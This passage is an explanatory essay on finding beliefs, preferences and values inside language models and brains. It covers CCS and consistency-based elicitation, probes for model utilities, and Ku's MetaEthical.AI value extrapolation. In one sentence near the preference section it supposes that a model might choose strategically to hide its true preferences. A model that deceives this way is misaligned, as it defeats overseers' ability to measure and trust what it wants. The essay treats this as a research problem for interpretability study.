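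The broadest test came in February 2026, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). It covered CCS and a range of other methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under conditions closer to real use, and found none of the methods reliable. When the prompt included a professor endorsing a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Normalising by cluster, which had worked well against Alice, did not help CCS much here.

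In another test, they used a prompt to ask whether political statements were factually correct. The answers from almost every method, including CCS, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics.

CCS did significantly worse than with balanced data when all the mathematics solutions in the search data were correct, as the arithmetic of normalisation would suggest. When all of them were incorrect, it did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. A user with no labels wouldn't know which case applied and could easily miss the failure.

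### More relations or more labels

An obvious response to these failures is to add relations, as the 2023 team had already suggested for truth. One candidate is the rule that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. Hänni turned this into the equation:

min(f(P), f(P → Q), 1 − f(Q)) = 0

If a feature gives 0.9 to P, 0.9 to "P implies Q" and only 0.2 to Q, the left side is 0.8, for a squared loss of 0.64. A banana detector would have trouble satisfying many rules of this kind, because the random words that end different sentences have no logical connection. In practice, though, "suppose P, then Q" can be hard to distinguish from "P and Q" in ordinary language. Hänni suggested starting with carefully chosen sentences, such as claims about the heights of famous buildings.

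Farquhar and colleagues expect richer relations to exclude trivial distractions but not the beliefs of simulated people. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what various political groups or famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as coherent as its own. This seems right for logical relations. No rule of logic refers to whose beliefs they are, so a coherent Alice would pass every logical test that a coherent model would.

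It is still largely unknown how much the extra relations would help in practice. Hänni said the experiments he proposed had not been run, and the 2024 work on clusters tested a repair to CCS instead. Canavan and colleagues explicitly left more sophisticated consistency properties out of their study, so their results are strong evidence against CCS as it stands but weaker evidence against the general framework. None of the experiments tested MetaEthical.AI.

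Other researchers have gone back to using some labels. In one test, Canavan and colleagues had methods recognise malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones. They scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. No label-free method got above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

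In October 2026, Jang, Lee and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They used labels to fit a probe for whether a model judged a proposed answer to be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.815, but fell to 0.650 when the prompt asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. They then recorded the activations for the same answer under different instructions, found the few directions that accounted for most of the differences, and removed those directions from the probe. This step needed no labels and brought the AUROC back up to 0.802. It uses a relation much like Hänni's, that a judgement should stay the same however one asks for it, but the labels determine which judgement the probe measures.

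Labels don't guarantee the right target either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only to cases where the true answer matches the answer prescribed by the context. Such a probe may track either one, and ordinary tests on similar cases won't show which. The paper's remedy was to include labelled examples in which the two answers differ. If a model has information that people lack, some of those labels would be very hard to obtain.

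## Finding preferences and values in brains and in neural networks

Hänni hoped to find other concepts besides truth, including preferences and utilities. These are closer to what Ku wants to find in a brain, but his proposals for finding them are harder to carry out, because the rules of rational preference put no limits on what an agent may want.

### Searching for preferences and utilities

Hänni proposed looking for preferences between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known chances of each outcome. The feature would take two lotteries and return a number between −1 and 1, with −1 meaning that the model prefers the first and 1 that it prefers the second. The relations come from four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

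- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- *Continuity*: if an agent prefers L to M and M to N, a small enough chance of getting N instead of L won't make L worse than M, and a small enough chance of getting L instead of N won't make N better than M.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers L to M also prefers a mixture of L and N to the same mixture of M and N.

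An agent that obeys all four chooses as if it had assigned a utility to every outcome and always took the lottery with the highest average utility.

Each axiom becomes a loss term. For independence, the term is:

−f(L, M) × f(pL + (1−p)N, pM + (1−p)N)

The lottery pL + (1−p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Suppose a feature returns −0.8 when comparing L with M, and −0.7 when comparing the mixtures of each with N. The direction of preference is the same in both comparisons, and the loss is −0.56. If the feature returned 0.7 for the mixtures instead, the loss would rise to 0.56.

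Hänni's other proposal is to look for the utilities themselves, using the rule that the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts:

U(pA + (1−p)B) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(B)

### Why the equation is not enough

Suppose lottery A gives £10 and 1 apple, and lottery B gives £0 and 4 apples. An even mixture gives each package half the time. Several quantities might serve as U:

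| Quantity | A | B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money, in pounds | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected apples | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Expected total value, with apples worth £2 each | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Least money one could get, in pounds | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The equation rules out the last row, where the mixture would have to score 5. The other three rows satisfy it, although A ranks higher on expected money and B ranks higher on expected apples. A model that understood the offer would probably represent both amounts, whichever it wanted. A quantity with its sign reversed also satisfies the equation, so the search couldn't distinguish a model that wanted money from one that wanted to avoid it.

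Hänni saw this problem himself, noting that the expectation of any random variable (any quantity that depends on the outcome) satisfies the relations in both proposals. More rules of logic might exclude some of the unwanted features in the search for truth, but more axioms of this kind wouldn't help here, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows an agent to assign any utilities it likes.

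As a remedy, he suggested prompting the model or fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task) so that its preferences become more prominent in its processing. This could work if the search tends to return whatever varies most in the activations, as it did in the later tests on truth. But fine-tuning a model to choose between lotteries might give it a new preference, and the search would then find the preference the researchers had just added. Hänni was more confident about a modest target. He thought it reasonable to look for expected money in a model such as GPT-4, without assuming that the model wants money.

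Networks that play games offer a better check because a game ends in a score that an estimate can be compared with, and a utility has no such score. Hänni proposed looking inside these networks for an estimate of how good a position is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Researchers could collect the positions where a candidate feature's value is between −0.2 and −0.1 and see whether the games that follow average about −0.15. They could also guide the search with a few labeled positions that are one move from victory.

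Another of Hänni's relations is that if a system plans by comparing its options, the value of its present situation should equal the value of the best option. He wanted to use this to detect planning, but it would also help to tell whether a model values apples or money. Suppose a model wants apples, can predict its own choices, and is offered either 1 apple and £10 (A) or 4 apples and £0 (B). It expects to choose B, so the number of apples it expects equals the larger number on offer, as the relation requires. The money it expects, £0, does not equal the larger amount on offer, so expected money doesn't satisfy the relation.

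### Beliefs and goals together

Hänni's most ambitious proposal extends this to a theory of decision-making. In what he called the "hyperoptimistic limit", someone has already solved decision theory, so we can write down exactly how beliefs, goals and actions should be related. We then look for a set of features related in that way, and find the model's beliefs and goals at the same time. He mentioned evidential expected utility maximisation as one candidate theory, under which an agent should take the action that it would be the best news to learn it had taken. Another is shard theory, in which an agent's values are many separate influences that different situations activate.

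This part of the 2023 post is the most similar to Ku's search for a decision algorithm. Both look for beliefs and preferences together because neither can be inferred from a choice alone. A model that picks B may prefer apples, or it may prefer money and wrongly believe that B contains it. Ku's candidate algorithms must also match the brain's responses to every possible input, including offers that would distinguish between these two explanations.

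The two approaches differ in how closely the brain or model must follow a theory. Hänni's version assumes that the model's beliefs and goals follow the chosen theory. If the model makes decisions in some other way, the features may not exist. Ku selects the most rational interpretation that fits, so her method can handle a brain that often decides badly, though she still has to define what it means to decide well.

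### Preferences measured from choices

Other researchers have since started from the choices that models make. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot. The researchers then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the chance of preferring x to y is:

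P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the gap between the utilities, relative to the noise, into a probability. For example, if x has a mean utility of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

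Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This is a sensible way to measure an average preference, but it can hide whether the answers depend on presentation. For example, a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent between all the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examined economic trade-offs and found that models' preferences change with how the options are presented.

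The same paper proves that a language model's ordinary way of choosing its next word fits a standard economic model of choice. The language model's internal scores for the possible words act as utilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much noise there is in the choice. We can therefore always assign utilities to the options in a single question. The harder test is whether the same utilities still fit the language model's choices when someone asks the question differently.

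In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, and estimated a utility for each task from the choices. They then fitted a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations for 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the estimated utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

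A probe like this might only detect which topics a model tends to choose, so Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses the direction the probe found. They added it to the activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. As they varied the strength, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much better evidence of a preference than satisfying the axioms, which a feature for expected apples could do without affecting any choice.

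It is less clear whose preference the probe measures. Under Gemma's default character, a helpful assistant, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil character, the order reversed. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, although they had fitted it to choices between tasks. In these models, a feature related to preference can look like one for truth, which further complicates searches that specify only a few relations.

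A model's choices can provide the labels that were missing in Hänni's original example of a model with unknown utilities, as long as the choices reflect its actual preferences. If the model chooses strategically to hide those preferences, the labels will be wrong, and a search that doesn't depend on its behaviour would be valuable again.

### What a preference is about

Even if a search found a person's preferences, we would still need to know what they were preferences for. Hänni's framework mostly avoids this question because the researchers choose the inputs. If they give a network the sentence "You receive four apples", they already know what it means. Ku can't avoid it, since she starts with a brain described only in physical terms.

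*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* starts from sense data, the states in which a brain registers what its senses detect. Each one refers to its own occurrence, so a sensation of pattering is at first only about that sensation. The brain then builds other meanings by combining sense data through logic and causal structure. A thought about rain might mean "whatever causes this pattering sound and this wet feeling".

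This approach could help rule out the inverted interpretation of a person's beliefs, which replaces "rain" with "dry weather" throughout. On that interpretation, the person becomes surer of dry weather whenever they sense pattering. In Ku's account, the sensation refers to itself, so one can't make the interpretation coherent by also reversing what the pattering means. The solution still depends on correctly identifying which brain states are sense data.

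A reader of Ku's 2021 talk doubted that anything inside a brain could determine what its states are about. He gave the example of a thermostat with a metal strip that bends with temperature and opens or closes a switch. We can't tell what temperature the thermostat is trying to bring about unless we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. He thought the same was true of people. A superintelligence that first met a human whose brain was wired for constant pleasure might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. The brains would be much the same, so the difference would have to come from their surroundings.

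Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs or desires refer only to their own sensory states. Presumably she would say that a thermostat's goal, if it has one, is about its metal strip and not the room. A system can refer to outside things only if the best explanation of its reasoning gives its states contents like "the cause of this and that sensory state". One sign would be that the system follows Pearl's rules for reasoning about causes. She applies this to desires as well as beliefs.

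Ku accepts that what a term refers to depends on the world, but thinks meaning is more than reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, yet they mean different things. Ku uses the philosophical notion of an *intension*, roughly a function that gives a term's reference in each possible world. In a world where some animals had hearts but no kidneys, the two phrases would apply to different animals. The function doesn't depend on which world is actual, so Ku can use it to explain behaviour by what happens inside the brain.

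The reader answered that he wasn't defending the view that outside causes fix meaning. He was asking "better explanation for whom?", since the being in question could already predict everything from physics. He would want to tell such a being to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. The exchange ends without a reply from Ku. The reader's suggestion also has a problem, because the being would have to find his standards in his brain before applying them, and that already requires a way to interpret brains.

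### From present preferences to idealised values

Finding a system's current preferences is different from finding what it ought to value, as with the smoker who tries to stop wanting cigarettes. The 2023 post doesn't claim to derive what a system ought to value from what it now prefers. Hänni lists "goodness according to humanity's CEV" among possible concepts. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He gives no relations for finding this concept, and a successful search would show only what the network represents as good in this sense.

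Ku addresses the second question by defining a person's *rational utility function* as the one their decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of value. The person's own higher-order preferences, which are about what to value and how to decide, determine what counts as better. Ku first tried to extract these preferences from the brain and apply them directly. She later concluded that brains are too messy for this, and that the AI would have to simulate many ways the person might develop and combine the results.

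The final version, in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, covers every possible continuation of the person. It weights each one by how well its decisions satisfy the person's higher-order standards (*optimality*), how free it is from unrelated changes (*agential identity*), and how likely it is. The AI then combines the continuations' utility functions using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many sets of preferences into one.

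As an invented example, take a smoker whose higher-order standards tell her to drop desires that she would reject on reflection. Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores:

| Continuation | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects and stops wanting to smoke | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| Never reflects and still wants to smoke | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.126 |
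| Loses the desire through a head injury | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The injury has almost no weight, even though it leads to the same desires as reflection. The first continuation has the most weight, but only by a small margin. If its likelihood fell to 0.1 and the second's rose to 0.8, the weights would be 0.081 and 0.144, and the version of her that never reflected would count most. The rule for combining the factors therefore strongly affects the result.

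One reader of the summary asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a person's character. One person's bias may be another's taste, he wrote, and much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. She expected this to include noise, bias and mere association, among other things. The AI has to simulate each continuation in particular circumstances, which will have their own influence on it, and agential identity is meant to correct for that. Ku also doesn't expect everyone to end up with the same values. Human standards probably overlap because of shared evolution, but they may differ in detail, and even a shared standard can take account of what a person is already like.

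This reply gives a clear criterion based on how a value changed, not on whether it is odd. The results can still be surprising. Suppose a simulated person comes to love jazz because a friend often plays it. By Ku's definition this is a distortion, unless picking up tastes from friends is acceptable by the person's own standards. The result therefore depends on having identified those standards correctly in the first stage.

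Another reader argued that people often hold moral views because of the status games they play, and that some of those games make them want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku answered that such biases are only one influence on our views, and that her method follows the influence of correct reasoning instead. In general, she gives little weight to conscious desires unless the standards we appeal to in reflection endorse them. Her answer works if the wish to stop reflecting is an outside pressure, but if it has become one of the person's higher-order standards, following those standards would mean leaving the views alone.

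Ku contrasted her method with a 2012 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which she criticised for simulating the entire person, biases included. She preferred to work out how people reason about values and extrapolate from that alone. Yet her final version also simulates whole continuations, for the reason she had given in 2019. It differs from Christiano's proposal in its weighting, so her criticism holds only to the extent that the AI can tell good reasoning from distortion.

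After idealising each person, the AI has to combine different people's values. It first translates each utility function from the person's concepts into the things in the world those concepts refer to, so that it can compare the functions. It then uses a second social welfare function to look for a compromise, which Ku describes as a centre of gravity.

A reader noticed that Ku's original version only ranked outcomes. A ranking of three outcomes doesn't determine whether the AI should choose the middle one or a coin flip between the best and the worst. If their utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the middle outcome is better than the flip, which averages 5, but if they are 10, 1 and 0, the flip is better, even though the ranking is the same. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to make the utility functions cover lotteries as well. The reader also pointed out that the compromise could change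 if the AI represented two outcomes as one, even when everyone agreed they were the same. Ku replied that this first version took the list of outcomes as given.
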